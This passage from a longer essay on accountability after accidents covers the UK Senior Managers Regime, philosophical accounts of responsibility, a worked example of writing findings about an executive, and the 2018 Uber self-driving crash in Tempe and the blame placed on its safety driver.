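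### The UK Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". It recommended assigning responsibilities to named people in advance. This led to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and later extended to insurers and most other financial firms. The regulators that run it are the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms treat customers and markets.

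The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes the regime's requirements. A regulator must approve senior managers before they start work. Each needs a written statement of their responsibilities, and the firm needs a map showing how these fit together. The firm must make someone senior responsible for each of several areas, including its culture and its arrangements for whistleblowers. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control the part of the business they run, and take similar care when they delegate. Under the certification part of the regime, employers must confirm every year that less senior staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

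The reasonable-steps standard matters to the comparison with Dekker's operators because a senior manager can meet it even if something goes wrong while they are in charge. Regulators are supposed to judge the steps the manager took, not the outcome, although they usually investigate because the outcome was bad.

The PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 after the bank's move to a new IT system went badly wrong, according to a guest article for the BSA, the building societies' trade body. The law firm Linklaters notes that the findings started from Abarca's statement of responsibilities, which identified him as the owner of the risk. He had shared some of those responsibilities with another senior manager, who does not appear in the findings. Assigning responsibilities in advance may lead investigators to stop at the person named as responsible, just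 as they once stopped at the person nearest the controls.

But Linklaters' later article *New SMCR fine* says the case was mainly about internal reporting and checking other people's assurances. An executive can do that checking, while an operator often cannot. A senior manager who reads about Abarca's fine learns that it is risky to accept an assurance without testing it. That lesson would have been useful at Texas City, where supervisors signed off equipment checks on a gauge they knew was faulty.

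### Changes in paperwork, behaviour and outcomes

In the PRA's survey, 97 percent of firms said they had built the regime into their ordinary work to some degree, beyond bare compliance, and some gave specific examples, such as better handovers between senior staff. The regime has also produced paperwork. In later replies to a 2025 government consultation, other firms complained about the certification rules for less senior employees. Those with many certified staff described thousands of individual assessments a year, and several respondents called the certificate itself a formality.

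Evidence about behaviour is mostly favourable, but it relies heavily on self-reporting by the industry. In the same survey, 94 percent of senior managers and 96 percent of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample covered less than a tenth of the roughly 1,500 institutions concerned. A sample of that size can be adequate if the firms are typical. A bigger problem is that banks were telling their own regulator whether its rules worked, and the PRA itself advises caution for this reason.

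The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58 percent in 2016 to 66 percent in 2019. Employees have less reason than their bosses to overstate the regime's benefits. However, the survey covered a wider range of staff over time, which could account for some of the rise, and there was no comparison with similar banks outside the regime.

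Australia introduced its own scheme for bankers, the Banking Executive Accountability Regime. *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* draws on a survey and 41 interviews in 15 organisations, with accountable executives and the people who report to them. It concludes that the regime made executives feel more accountable and manage risk more actively and carefully. This is some evidence that executives ask more questions when they are afraid, or at least when they expect to have to explain themselves. Interviewing subordinates was sensible because they can see whether their boss has changed, though they may not feel free to say so.

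None of these figures shows whether the rules reduced the number of banks that got into trouble or customers who lost money. That effect is hard to isolate because serious bank failures are rare and regulators also changed the rules on pay over the same period. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious events that led them to reduce someone's variable pay, but the PRA could not confirm that the new regime had added to the effect of the pay rules.

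An interview study reported on Oxford Law Blogs (2024) found that personal accountability had little effect on recruitment and retention in senior jobs. Critics had expected it to frighten good candidates away or make them ask for more money, but the interviewees did not support stories of candidates demanding "danger money". Slow approvals caused more trouble, particularly for candidates from abroad.

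### How often regulators punish senior managers

In 2018 the two regulators jointly fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for mishandling a whistleblower's complaint, according to GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*. *Rumblings over UK review of 'bad apples' regime*, whose headline uses a common nickname for the rules, reports that he was the only person to face enforcement action in the first six years and that the FCA had opened 53 investigations.

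Staley's fine suggests that punishing people does not always discourage reporting. A bank employee thinking of reporting a problem has more to fear from the chief executive than from the regulator, so a fine for mishandling a complaint may make the next whistleblower feel safer. The effect depends on what the punishment is for. Fining executives who mistreat the people bringing them bad news should protect those people, although fining an executive for admitting a mistake would discourage admissions.

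A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"* notes that the PRA's fine against Iain Hunter, the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, was only the third successful case against a senior manager under the regime's conduct rules. Many more investigations end with no penalty. The law firm HSF Kramer (2024) obtained FCA figures showing that the regulator opened 12 cases against senior managers in 2022, 11 in 2023 and one in the first ten months of 2024. Since 2022 it had taken action in two cases and closed at least 28 without any. The FCA's chief executive wanted no more than a third of its cases to end without action. Investigations later picked up. Ashurst's *A View From The Exchange* (2025) reports new cases against seven senior managers, three of them chief executives, between November 2024 and July 2025, though Ashurst suspects that they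 work at smaller firms.

Employers seldom reported senior managers either. Firms must notify the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notifications about senior managers in an industry with roughly 7,850 senior posts, or about one a year for every 2,200 posts.

Very few senior managers may have misbehaved, but the rules also give firms a reason to keep quiet. A formal written warning triggers a notification, while an informal conversation does not. The PRA found that firms were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment in their references, and wondered whether some employers were using references too punitively. A company may avoid issuing a formal warning if it knows that doing so could end a colleague's career. If so, the mechanism Dekker describes also operates in the boardroom, except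 that the company, rather than the person who made the mistake, withholds the report.

There have been few penalties, so fear of fines alone probably doesn't explain the changes in the surveys. If those changes are real, a more plausible cause is that supervisors kept asking questions. In letters to firms, the PRA increasingly asks for the name of the senior manager who will deal with a particular risk. That manager then has to report progress, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The PRA also says that early nervousness has faded as people got used to the rules, which would be a problem if nervousness had been the main cause of the changes.

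### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The British government and the two regulators now want to halve the regime's burden on firms. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (April 2026), which followed a 2025 consultation, says that several legal requirements do not improve governance or conduct any further. The government plans to take the certification rules out of primary legislation so that the regulators can replace them with lighter ones. It would also let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. Parliament must pass a new law first.

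The regulators made smaller changes immediately. According to the FCA (2026), they removed overlapping certification roles, cutting the total by about 15 percent, and raised by 30 percent many of the size thresholds above which firms face stricter rules. They planned to consult on wider changes later in 2026.

Under these plans, senior managers would keep their individual duties, including those whom the regulators no longer approve in advance. The government therefore hopes to remove much of the paperwork without making managers behave worse. That may work for the annual certificates. It is less certain to work for another proposal, which would repeal the statutory duty to notify regulators when staff break the conduct rules and let the regulators decide whether to require notification in their own rulebooks. Firms sent few notifications even when the law required them. Most of those asking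 for relief were the firms that pay for compliance, and a minority of respondents warned that the changes could weaken individual accountability.

### Dismissing the chief executive

Companies can act against an executive much faster than a regulator can. ENR, a construction magazine, describes a chief executive who replaced the construction manager after an accident and thought the project would now be safe. He did not find out why the crew had been rushing. The job was over budget, and the workers knew the chief executive disliked such jobs and might give them less work in future. The new manager would have taken over a crew that still had this worry.

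A board can make the same mistake with its chief executive, and may also benefit from it. Suppose the directors of the invented chemical company dismiss their chief executive a week after the explosion. Reporters have been asking who set the savings target, and it was the board. The directors can now say that the former chief executive decided to cut the night shift, which is true but incomplete. The person who could best describe what the directors had asked for has left, perhaps with a settlement that discourages talking to reporters. The loan and the dividend haven't changed, so the directors give the successor the same target, and nobody restores the second operator.

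The dismissal might also do some good, because a successor can restore the shift on the first day, which no replacement operator could do. An outsider could check whether the board was protecting itself or fixing the plant by comparing the successor's savings target, bonus terms and maintenance budget with the predecessor's. If all three are the same, the company has replaced the executive without changing the conditions the predecessor worked under.

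### Desai's study of heart surgery

In *Learning through the Distribution of Failures within an Organization* (2015), the management researcher Vinit Desai studied how organisations respond when their failures seem to come from a few people. He used records of heart bypass operations in California from 2003 to 2010, and predicted that hospitals would learn less when deaths were concentrated among a few surgeons than when they were spread across many.

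The results from more than 115 hospitals fitted his prediction. Death rates fell most where deaths were spread across surgeons (CU Denver Business School, 2015), and those hospitals tended to change their procedures. Where a few surgeons accounted for the deaths, surgeons tended to leave, but Fortune (2015) reports that death rates did not fall after the weaker ones had gone. In one hospital, half the surgeons had lost at least one bypass patient within two years. The hospital introduced new protocols, training and committees to find problems, and no bypass patients died the following year.

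That last result is weaker evidence than it seems. If a hospital performs 100 operations a year and each patient has a 3 percent chance of dying, it will have no deaths in about one year out of 20. Among 115 such hospitals, about five or six would have no deaths in a given year by luck. The comparison across all the hospitals is better evidence, but Desai could not assign deaths to surgeons at random, and hospitals with concentrated deaths may have differed in other ways.

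*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* reports that the usual statistical method for studying whether organisations learn from failure found strong signs of learning in simulated data where no learning took place. With improved methods and real data on liver transplants, the direct evidence of learning disappeared. Desai asked a slightly different question, comparing patterns of failure, but his result would be more convincing if it passed a similar test.

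Desai thinks that people who can trace failures to a few individuals investigate less thoroughly, whether or not they have picked the right individuals. This may apply to boards as well as hospitals, so a board may stop investigating once it has blamed an executive. But replacing a chief executive could be more useful than replacing a surgeon. A hospital's procedures stay the same when a surgeon leaves, while a new chief executive has the authority to change an organization's procedures if the board allows it.

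### Why a quiet period shows little

Boards often point to the accident-free years that follow a dismissal. A company with a 2 percent chance of a major accident each year has about a 90 percent chance of going five years without one (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). If 100 such companies dismissed their chief executives and changed nothing else, about 90 would have no major accident in the next five years.

If the new chief executives really did halve the risk of an accident to 1 percent a year, about 95 of the 100 companies would go five years without one. Such a period is therefore almost as likely at a company that changed nothing as at one that halved its risk. A second accident would be better evidence, because it is about twice as likely if nothing changed, but it could still be bad luck. At a company that changed nothing, where the risk is 2 percent a year, another accident becomes more likely than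 not only after about 35 years.

NASA lost no shuttles in the seventeen years between *Challenger* and *Columbia*, which misleadingly suggested that its safety had improved. Finding out sooner whether a company has improved requires measuring things that change every month, such as overdue inspections, faulty alarms, or shifts with only one operator.

### Penalties that depend on a disaster

The same arithmetic weakens the case for deterring executives with penalties after a disaster. Bhardwaj's *Avoiding man-made disasters like Grenfell* argues for such penalties because executives gain from cutting costs and rarely lose when people die. Boeing paid hundreds of millions of dollars in fines after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, while its chief executive left with tens of millions in pay. BP recovered £1.8 million from its chief executive, Bernard Looney, after he failed to tell the board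 about personal relationships at work, and Bhardwaj argues that a company could surely do the same after a disaster.

He is right that the incentives are lopsided, but a penalty that applies only after an accident has to be very large to correct them. If an executive stays for five years and makes a cut that raises the yearly risk of an accident from 1 to 2 percent, the chance of an accident in that time rises from about 5 to about 10 percent. A £10 million penalty would then cost the executive an extra £470,000 on average, so someone who cared only about money would still make the cut for a £500,000 bonus. Extending the penalty to accidents after the executive has left would help, since equipment often takes years to fail.

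Most executives presumably care about more than money, and none knows the risk so exactly. But a penalty that depends on a disaster also depends on luck. Two executives can make the same cut, and only the one whose plant explodes will be punished. A duty to find out how a cut will affect safety avoids both problems, because a regulator or board can check whether the executive has met that duty even in a year without an explosion.

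### When "no blame" hides decisions

Some organisations have tried to protect reporting by telling their investigators not to blame anyone. *The Unintended Consequences of No Blame Ideology for Incident Investigation* (Sherratt, 2023) describes how this can go wrong. The research analysed 34 simulated interviews with construction safety experts in the United States as part of a project on cognitive bias, and the problem with "no blame" was found by accident.

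Interviewers determined not to blame people became reluctant to ask what anyone had done or decided. They asked about equipment, paperwork and procedures instead, because finding fault with those would hurt nobody's feelings. Sherratt calls this "New Blame". In extreme cases an accident starts to resemble an act of God, caused by vague forces that nobody is responsible for or can learn from. Sherratt concludes that a dogmatic no-blame policy can obstruct learning as much as punishment does.

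The interviews were simulations, and people may be bolder or more timid when a colleague has really died. They also concerned construction incidents rather than decisions at head office. But an investigator would find it at least as easy to avoid awkward questions about a chief executive, who may be paying for the investigation. In the report on the invented plant, the investigator could accurately write that "staffing levels had fallen" and "resources were tight" without revealing that the chief executive approved the single-operator shift in March, or whether anyone had mentioned the alarms.

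Dekker's method does not require this reticence, because investigators have to ask about an action to find out why it made sense. At the invented plant, the investigator could promise the day-shift operator that nobody will punish her for reporting the two similar buttons. The company gives up little by making this promise, because without it she would probably say nothing. The promise is no reason to leave the chief executive's approval of the night shift out of the report, since that decision is already in the minutes.

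## Kinds of responsibility and how to write a finding about an executive

An investigator who reports that the chief executive approved the single-operator shift may add that the chief executive was "responsible" for the explosion. "Responsible" has several meanings, and critics and defenders of blaming executives often use different ones, so they can seem to disagree more than they do.

### Hart's senses of responsibility

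In the 1960s the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated four meanings of "responsible" with an invented story about a sea captain. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job (role-responsibility). He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it (causal responsibility). Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane (capacity-responsibility). A court then held him responsible for negligence, which exposed him to a penalty (liability-responsibility).

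Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, use Hart's distinctions to work out who was responsible for what in an accident. They count a person as causally responsible if the person's act was a cause, even if it was not the only or most important one. For a role-responsibility to be fair, they say, the duty should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. For example, a company should not require an engineer to deliver on time if that conflicts with the duty to deliver something safe. They leave out capacity because they assume the people involved have it.

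Critics mainly attack the causal claim that an executive's error is the whole explanation for a disaster, and the claim that an executive who helped to cause one is therefore liable to blame or punishment. Defenders of naming executives mostly rely on role-responsibility and on the more modest causal claim that the executive's decision was one cause among several. Neither side much disputes capacity. The local rationality principle is about what a competent person could see from a particular position, so an executive who appeals to it is not pleading incompetence.

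Both sides can therefore be right about the same case. The chief executive of the chemical company may have contributed to the explosion by neglecting a duty to ask about the alarms, even if that neglect doesn't fully explain it and doesn't merit prison. The two sides still disagree about when someone in that position deserves blame.

### When many people contributed

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. The problem is that so many people contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. Thompson rejected giving all the responsibility to the person at the top, because ministers would then be blamed for things they could not have known or prevented. He also rejected collective responsibility, since it leaves nobody in particular to answer for the decision. He proposed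 judging each official separately, by what the official contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it.

On Thompson's view, executives cannot excuse themselves by pointing to the number of other contributors or by saying that someone else would have made the same cut. The second point matters for the substitution test, but the executive still made the cut. Thompson also limits the excuse of ignorance. A chief executive could not have predicted which alarm an operator would miss, but could have expected a tired operator working alone to miss one eventually.

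Thompson's approach requires identifying each person's contribution, which is difficult when a group decides. Suppose a board of seven approves a maintenance cut by six votes to one. No director could have changed the result alone, so if a cause must be something the outcome depended on, none of the six votes was a cause. Porter and colleagues prefer the NESS test, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Any four votes were enough to approve the cut, and in a set of exactly four, each vote is necessary. Each of the six votes belongs to such a set, so all six directors who voted for the cut helped cause it.

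The best objection to Thompson is that individual shares of blame may add up to much less than the harm seems to warrant. List (2019) calls this shortfall a responsibility gap in *Group Responsibility*. Everyone may act reasonably in their own circumstances and still produce a terrible result together. His example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise* case, in which the courts could not give weight to the sloppiness of the whole company because they needed to find a guilty individual.

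List and the philosopher Philip Pettit, who developed the theory together, argue that an organised company can be responsible in its own right. It must be able to judge whether its choices are right or wrong and to act on those judgments. It also needs access to the relevant information and control over what it does.

A group can reach a decision that none of its members agrees with. For example, three judges may have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable only if he did something, the contract prohibited it, and the contract was valid. Each judge thinks a different one of these conditions is not met and the other two are, so each would clear the defendant. But two of the three judges think each condition is met, so the court finds him liable if it votes on the conditions separately.

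Companies can reach decisions in a similar way. The finance department confirms that a cut would save enough money, engineers confirm that the remaining inspections meet the legal minimum, and the staffing department confirms that nobody will exceed the permitted hours. Each approves its own part, and nobody judges whether the plant would still be safe. The executive who set up this procedure bears some responsibility, even if they never saw that particular cut.

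List allows for this, because he thinks individuals can bear responsibility for roles they knowingly and voluntarily play in a group's conduct. They may carry out its decisions as managers, authorise them as directors or owners, or design the organisation itself. A chief executive can do all three. At BP, Browne set the savings target, and the company's leaders decided what safety information refineries had to report. List would also let powerful companies operate only if they could show that their procedures meet his conditions for responsibility.

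*The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* accepts that companies can bear moral responsibility but argues that people should not assign it to them, because doing so conflicts with the values of a liberal society and achieves nothing useful that they could not achieve in other ways. The second reason is strong for safety, because a regulator can order a company to repair its alarms without deciding whether the company is morally guilty. But the objection is about the company's guilt, so it gives no reason to ignore the person who designed its procedures.

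### Responsibility without personal fault

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought people were too quick to look for someone guilty. She wrote about the clothing trade, in which millions of shoppers, retailers and factory owners follow ordinary rules and together keep sweatshop workers in terrible conditions. On what she called the liability model, people look back at a harm, identify who caused it, and usually clear everyone else. Young wanted to keep that model for cases where someone has done a recognisable wrong. For sweatshops she proposed a forward-looking responsibility, shared by everyone whose actions help sustain the conditions. They have to work with others to change those conditions, though they need not feel guilty, and those with more power generally have to do more.

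Executives have a lot of power, so Young's theory gives them demanding duties even when they are blameless. Someone who became chief executive of the chemical company a week before the explosion would have had no part in cutting the night shift, but would still have to restore it. The directors, the bank and the owners would share the duty to make that affordable.

Martha Nussbaum made the best-known objection in her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). If people have a duty to change something and do nothing, then after a while they have failed in that duty, and it is hard to see why nobody may blame them. If they were never open to blame, they could postpone the work forever. BP's leaders illustrate her point, because years after Grangemouth they still had not improved what refineries reported. The same question of blame would arise for the chemical company's new chief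 executive if the night shift still had only one operator a year later.

The legal scholar Amy Sepinwall goes much further than Young, because she thinks executives can deserve blame and even punishment without having done anything wrong. She defends the American responsible corporate officer doctrine, under which prosecutors can charge executives who had the authority to prevent their company's crime and did not, even if they neither took part in it nor knew about it. Other defenders of the doctrine treat it as a kind of negligence rule. Sepinwall (2014), in *Responsible Shares and Shared Responsibility*, rejects that defence because a negligent executive would deserve punishment on ordinary principles anyway.

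She develops the theory in *Crossing the Fault Line in Corporate Criminal Law* (2015), where she divides any claim of responsibility into four parts:

- The object is what the person is responsible for, in this case the company's crime.
- The connection is how the person relates to it. Executives help to keep the company able to act at all.
- The ground is what makes that connection blameworthy. For executives, she argues, it is the loyalty to the company that their job demands.
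- The magnitude is how much blame they deserve. It depends on how serious the crime was and how much loyalty the company expects, but not on how much they contributed.

Sepinwall's argument for this ground of responsibility starts from praise. According to a story she uses, a janitor at Frito-Lay invented Flamin' Hot Cheetos, which became the snack company's best-selling line. People praise the company's president for a success like this although he did not create the product. Similarly, the chief executive of PepsiCo, which owns Frito-Lay, qualified for a bonus in 2005 because the company had reached its earnings target, and nobody had to show that he was the reason. Sepinwall therefore thinks that bonuses acknowledge an executive's commitment to the company, and that executives who are committed in this way should also accept blame when it commits a crime, although those who protested beforehand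 may have a defence.

Sepinwall concedes a lot to critics of blaming executives. She cites management research suggesting that chief executives have only a small effect on how well their companies perform, and her theory allows blame even if an executive made no difference to the crime. Porter and colleagues, by contrast, treat causal responsibility as a condition of both moral responsibility and legal liability. Sepinwall's theory may have merit in criminal law, but it is little help in explaining an accident. An investigator who followed it could write much the same finding about the head of any company that broke the law, and would not learn which decision to change.

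The best objection to Sepinwall's theory is that an undeserved conviction can deprive an innocent person of their liberty and reputation, whereas an undeserved bonus costs the shareholders some money. She replies that executives who took no part should face much milder penalties than those who did, but the public will still take a conviction to mean that the person committed a crime. Hasnas (2019) raises a practical objection in *The Real Danger of the Responsibility Surplus*, arguing that extending such liability would probably increase corporate crime and delay efforts to build cultures that discourage it.

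### Dekker's restorative questions

In his later work on just culture, Dekker asks who is hurt, what they need, and who is obliged to meet those needs. These questions replace the usual ones about which rule someone broke and how severe the penalty should be. They come from restorative justice, in which people who caused harm meet those they harmed and try to agree on how to repair it.

After the explosion at the chemical plant, injured workers need medical care and income, and bereaved families need an honest account of what happened. People who live nearby need to know whether another tank could explode. The operator who missed the alarm has probably suffered too, and may need counselling and a promise that the company will not scapegoat him.

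The operator can meet very few of these needs. He can apologise and describe what happened that night, but he cannot pay for anyone's care, replace the sensors or release the budget papers. The chief executive can do all three, and is the only person who can explain why the cut fell on the night shift. An executive therefore owes more than an operator under Dekker's questions, beginning with an explanation to the people who were hurt.

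An executive can also turn this into a formality. "I take full responsibility" is easy to say, and it may discourage people from asking what the executive decided. Lupton and Warren (2016), in *Managing Without Blame*, describe a similar problem on the railways. Train drivers readily accepted that they had made errors because nobody would blame them, and this hindered investigations into systemic failures. The families at the chemical plant would need someone independent to run the meeting and check that the chief executive kept any promises.

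The restorative questions do not remove blame either. Lupton and Warren contrast blame as a sanction with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account, in which blaming someone means judging that they have damaged a relationship and treating them differently as a result. Workers who stop believing the chief executive's safety assurances are blaming the executive in this sense, even if the company has a no-blame policy. Working sensors and a second operator might restore their trust, but a penalty would not.

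### How CAST treats managers

Leveson's method for investigating accidents, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), applies the same questions to managers as to operators. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* list flawed management decisions, operator error and flaws in the physical design among the factors in almost every accident. Investigators who pick one of these as the root cause fix symptoms while the process that produced them continues.

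A CAST investigator examining a manager's role asks what the manager's safety duties were, what information the manager had, why the decision made sense, and what feedback was missing. Dobbe (2022) sets out the theory behind these questions in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. Leveson's control structure includes safety constraints and feedback. Anyone who controls a process also needs a way to affect it and a model of how it works. According to Leveson, accidents often happen when the controller's model does not match the real process.

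The chief executive of the chemical company had the authority to set staffing levels. Suppose the monthly safety report gave the number of injuries but left out false alarms. The chief executive might then have believed that the alarms were reliable and that one operator could manage them, in which case the staffing cut would have made sense. The investigator would recommend adding false alarms to the report and ask who had decided what went into it.

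Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, treats setting up reporting systems as part of an officer's job. Snell & Wilmer's *Delaware Confirms Officers, Not Just Directors, Owe Corporate Oversight Duties* describes a ruling that officers are better placed than directors to set up information systems and notice warning signs. Officers run the company every day, while directors meet only a few times a year.

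The questions in CAST help an investigator understand a manager's decision without excusing or condemning it. But if the investigator lists 30 contributing factors, from a worn seal to a budget, readers will not know how much the chief executive's part mattered. To name an executive fairly, the investigator needs to meet further conditions.

### Five tests for a finding that names an executive

The arguments so far suggest five tests. A finding that passes all of them can name an executive without repeating the bad-apple error.

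1. **A specific decision.** The finding says what the executive decided and when. Refusing a request counts as a decision, and so does choosing what subordinates must report.
2. **Authority to decide otherwise.** The executive had at least one other realistic option and the power to choose it.
3. **Information available then.** The finding relies on what the executive knew before the accident, or could have learned by making reasonable inquiries.
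4. **A traced effect on conditions.** Evidence connects the decision to particular equipment, staffing or working hours at the place where people got hurt.
5. **A remedy that changes the position.** The recommendation would also constrain or help the next person in the job.

The third test's reference to reasonable inquiries serves the same purpose as the Australian duty of due diligence. An investigator still has to say which question the executive should have asked and why it would have seemed worth asking at the time.

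The tests work badly for gradual decline. If five successive executives each cut a maintenance budget by 5 percent, the budget ends up about 23 percent smaller (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77), but perhaps no single cut had a traceable effect. An honest investigator might then name no executive for the cuts. If one of the five had stopped measuring overdue repairs, though, the investigator could test that decision separately.

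### One finding written three ways

In an invented example, a company stores frozen food in four warehouses cooled with ammonia, a toxic gas. The board tells the chief executive to save £3 million a year. On 1 January she cuts the maintenance budget by 25 percent, from £8 million to £6 million, and takes the other £1 million from marketing.

About 200 safety inspections fall due every month. Before the cut, staff completed 200 a month and had a steady backlog of about 60. After the cut they complete only 150, so the backlog grows by 50 a month and reaches 210 at the end of March. The maintenance manager emails the chief executive this figure and asks for £300,000 a year to get back to 200 inspections a month. She replies that he should keep to the budget and raise the matter again at the year-end review.

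By the end of September the backlog is 510. The manager writes a second warning, which mentions ammonia valves. It appears on page 31 of a 60-page pack for senior executives. Nobody replies. On 3 December a corroded valve breaks and the escaping ammonia kills two workers.

The valve was due for inspection at the end of September. With 60 jobs waiting and 200 completed each month, staff would have reached it in about nine days. With 510 waiting and 150 completed each month, they would have reached it in 3.4 months, in the middle of January. Engineers who examine the broken valve say that an inspector would have seen the corrosion in October.

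An investigator could write the finding as a judgment of the chief executive's character:

> The chief executive was reckless. She put profit before safety, and two people died. The company should replace her.

The investigator could also describe a system in which nobody decides anything:

> Financial pressure reduced maintenance capacity. A backlog developed, communication proved ineffective and the safety culture weakened. The company should strengthen its safety culture.

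Or the finding could describe a decision inside a system:

> To meet a savings target from the board, the chief executive cut maintenance by 25 percent without asking how this would affect inspections. She could have made some of the savings elsewhere. In March the maintenance manager told her that overdue inspections had risen from 60 to 210 and that £300,000 a year would restore the earlier rate. She told him to keep to the budget. She says she assumed staff would inspect the most dangerous equipment first, and no report she had received by then listed ammonia valves separately. A later warning mentioned them, but we cannot establish that she read it. Without the cut, staff would probably have inspected the valve in October and found the corrosion. Before any future maintenance cut, the chief executive should give the board a forecast of overdue safety inspections. Site managers should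 shut down ammonia equipment whose inspection is more than 30 days late.

| Test | Character judgment | System with no decision-makers | Decision inside a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific decision | Fails: gives a trait and a motive | Fails: nobody makes the cut | Passes: the January cut and the reply in March |
| Authority to decide otherwise | Fails: takes it for granted | Fails: mentions only pressure | Passes: she could have saved money elsewhere |
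| Information available then | Fails: does not say what she knew | Fails: does not say who knew what | Passes on the first warning; leaves the second open |
| Traced effect on conditions | Fails: goes straight from motive to deaths | Partly passes: links money to the backlog but not to the valve | Passes: inspection in October instead of January |
| Remedy that changes the position | Fails: changes only the person | Fails: too vague for anyone to check | Passes: applies to any chief executive |

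The character judgment could still turn out to be true, but it is the harshest of the three findings and has the weakest evidence in the file. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so the investigator would need evidence that the chief executive knew about the valves. Only the second warning mentioned them, and she may never have read it.

Almost everything in the finding that leaves out decision-makers is accurate, which makes it harder to criticise. Its vaguest phrase is "safety culture". In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, Reason (1997) describes a disagreement among social scientists about whether culture is something an organisation has, which managers can change, or something it is, which emerges from the beliefs of everyone in it. Readers can't tell which the investigator means, or whether anyone at the company could have changed the culture.

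The £300,000 figure is more important to the longest finding than any adjective. Restoring the inspections would have cost 15 percent of the £2 million saved on maintenance, so the chief executive could have restored them and kept £1.7 million of the saving. She had to save money to meet the board's target, but that does not explain why she refused this request. The investigator could apply the same five tests to the directors, who set the target and might have asked how it would affect maintenance.

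This finding also covers only some of Hart's senses of responsibility. It describes the chief executive's role and her causal contribution, and leaves a court or the board to decide her liability. The recommendations do not depend on that decision. If she leaves, a successor who wants to make the same 25 percent cut will first have to tell the board that the backlog would grow from 60 inspections to 660 within a year.

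## Who was blamed after accidents and incidents at AI companies

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they charged the safety driver, an employee who sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. Federal investigators published a detailed account of how Uber had designed the software, supervised its drivers and organised its testing, so readers can compare what the driver did with decisions other people had made before she started the car.

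### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. Over the next four seconds, the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each switch erased the record of her earlier positions, so the software could not calculate that she was walking into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

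The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as its designers intended. This delay, which they called action suppression, gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but no alarm alerted her until 0.2 seconds before impact.

The board's figures for speed and braking imply that when the pause began, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg and needed about 68 feet to stop with its brakes fully on. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so if it had braked fully at that point, the car would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly than the 39 miles per hour it was doing. Uber's software could not have braked that hard, because its designers had capped its braking below what the car could do and had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

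Uber told investigators that it added the pause because it was worried about false alarms, which would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. In the previous 18 months, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the Uber. The board does not connect these figures with the pause, but engineers who saw them could reasonably have wanted fewer sudden stops. Their decision resembles the Strasbourg airline's choice to do without a warning system that often gave false alarms.

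### What the driver's distraction explains

The driver had put her personal phone in the centre console before setting off. In-car video showed her looking down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and she looked up from the last glance about a second before the impact. The board concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

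At the sentencing hearing, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the prosecutor told the judge that the backup driver "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her failure to do so explains why nobody took the wheel in time, but not why the car needed a human to intervene, why she was alone in it, or why nobody at Uber had noticed what she was doing.

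The board also considered why a driver's attention might lapse. It wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. They tend to stop checking the system properly, which researchers call automation complacency, and they detect failures less well when failures are rare. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The driver had already completed one loop that night, and she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without consequence on the stretch of road where the crash later happened.

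Dekker's local rationality principle can explain why a driver's mind wanders after half an hour of watching a car drive itself. It explains less well why this driver would stream a television programme at the wheel, which she knew Uber's rules forbade. Her lawyers disputed that account, saying that she was looking at a messaging app used by Uber employees, on a work phone on her knee, while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, part of the distraction came from work. But she had earlier told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, and the tablet's records showed that she was not. She pleaded guilty before a trial, so no jury decided between these versions.

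Uber's records are better evidence for a substitution test. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 drivers who had broken its phone policy. The true number may have been much higher, because supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the driver-facing cameras, and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. Uber's disciplinary policy listed dismissal as the penalty for using a phone at the wheel, but the company dismissed nine of the 18 and retrained the others. The records show that Uber knew about phone use before the crash, though not that most drivers would have streamed a programme.

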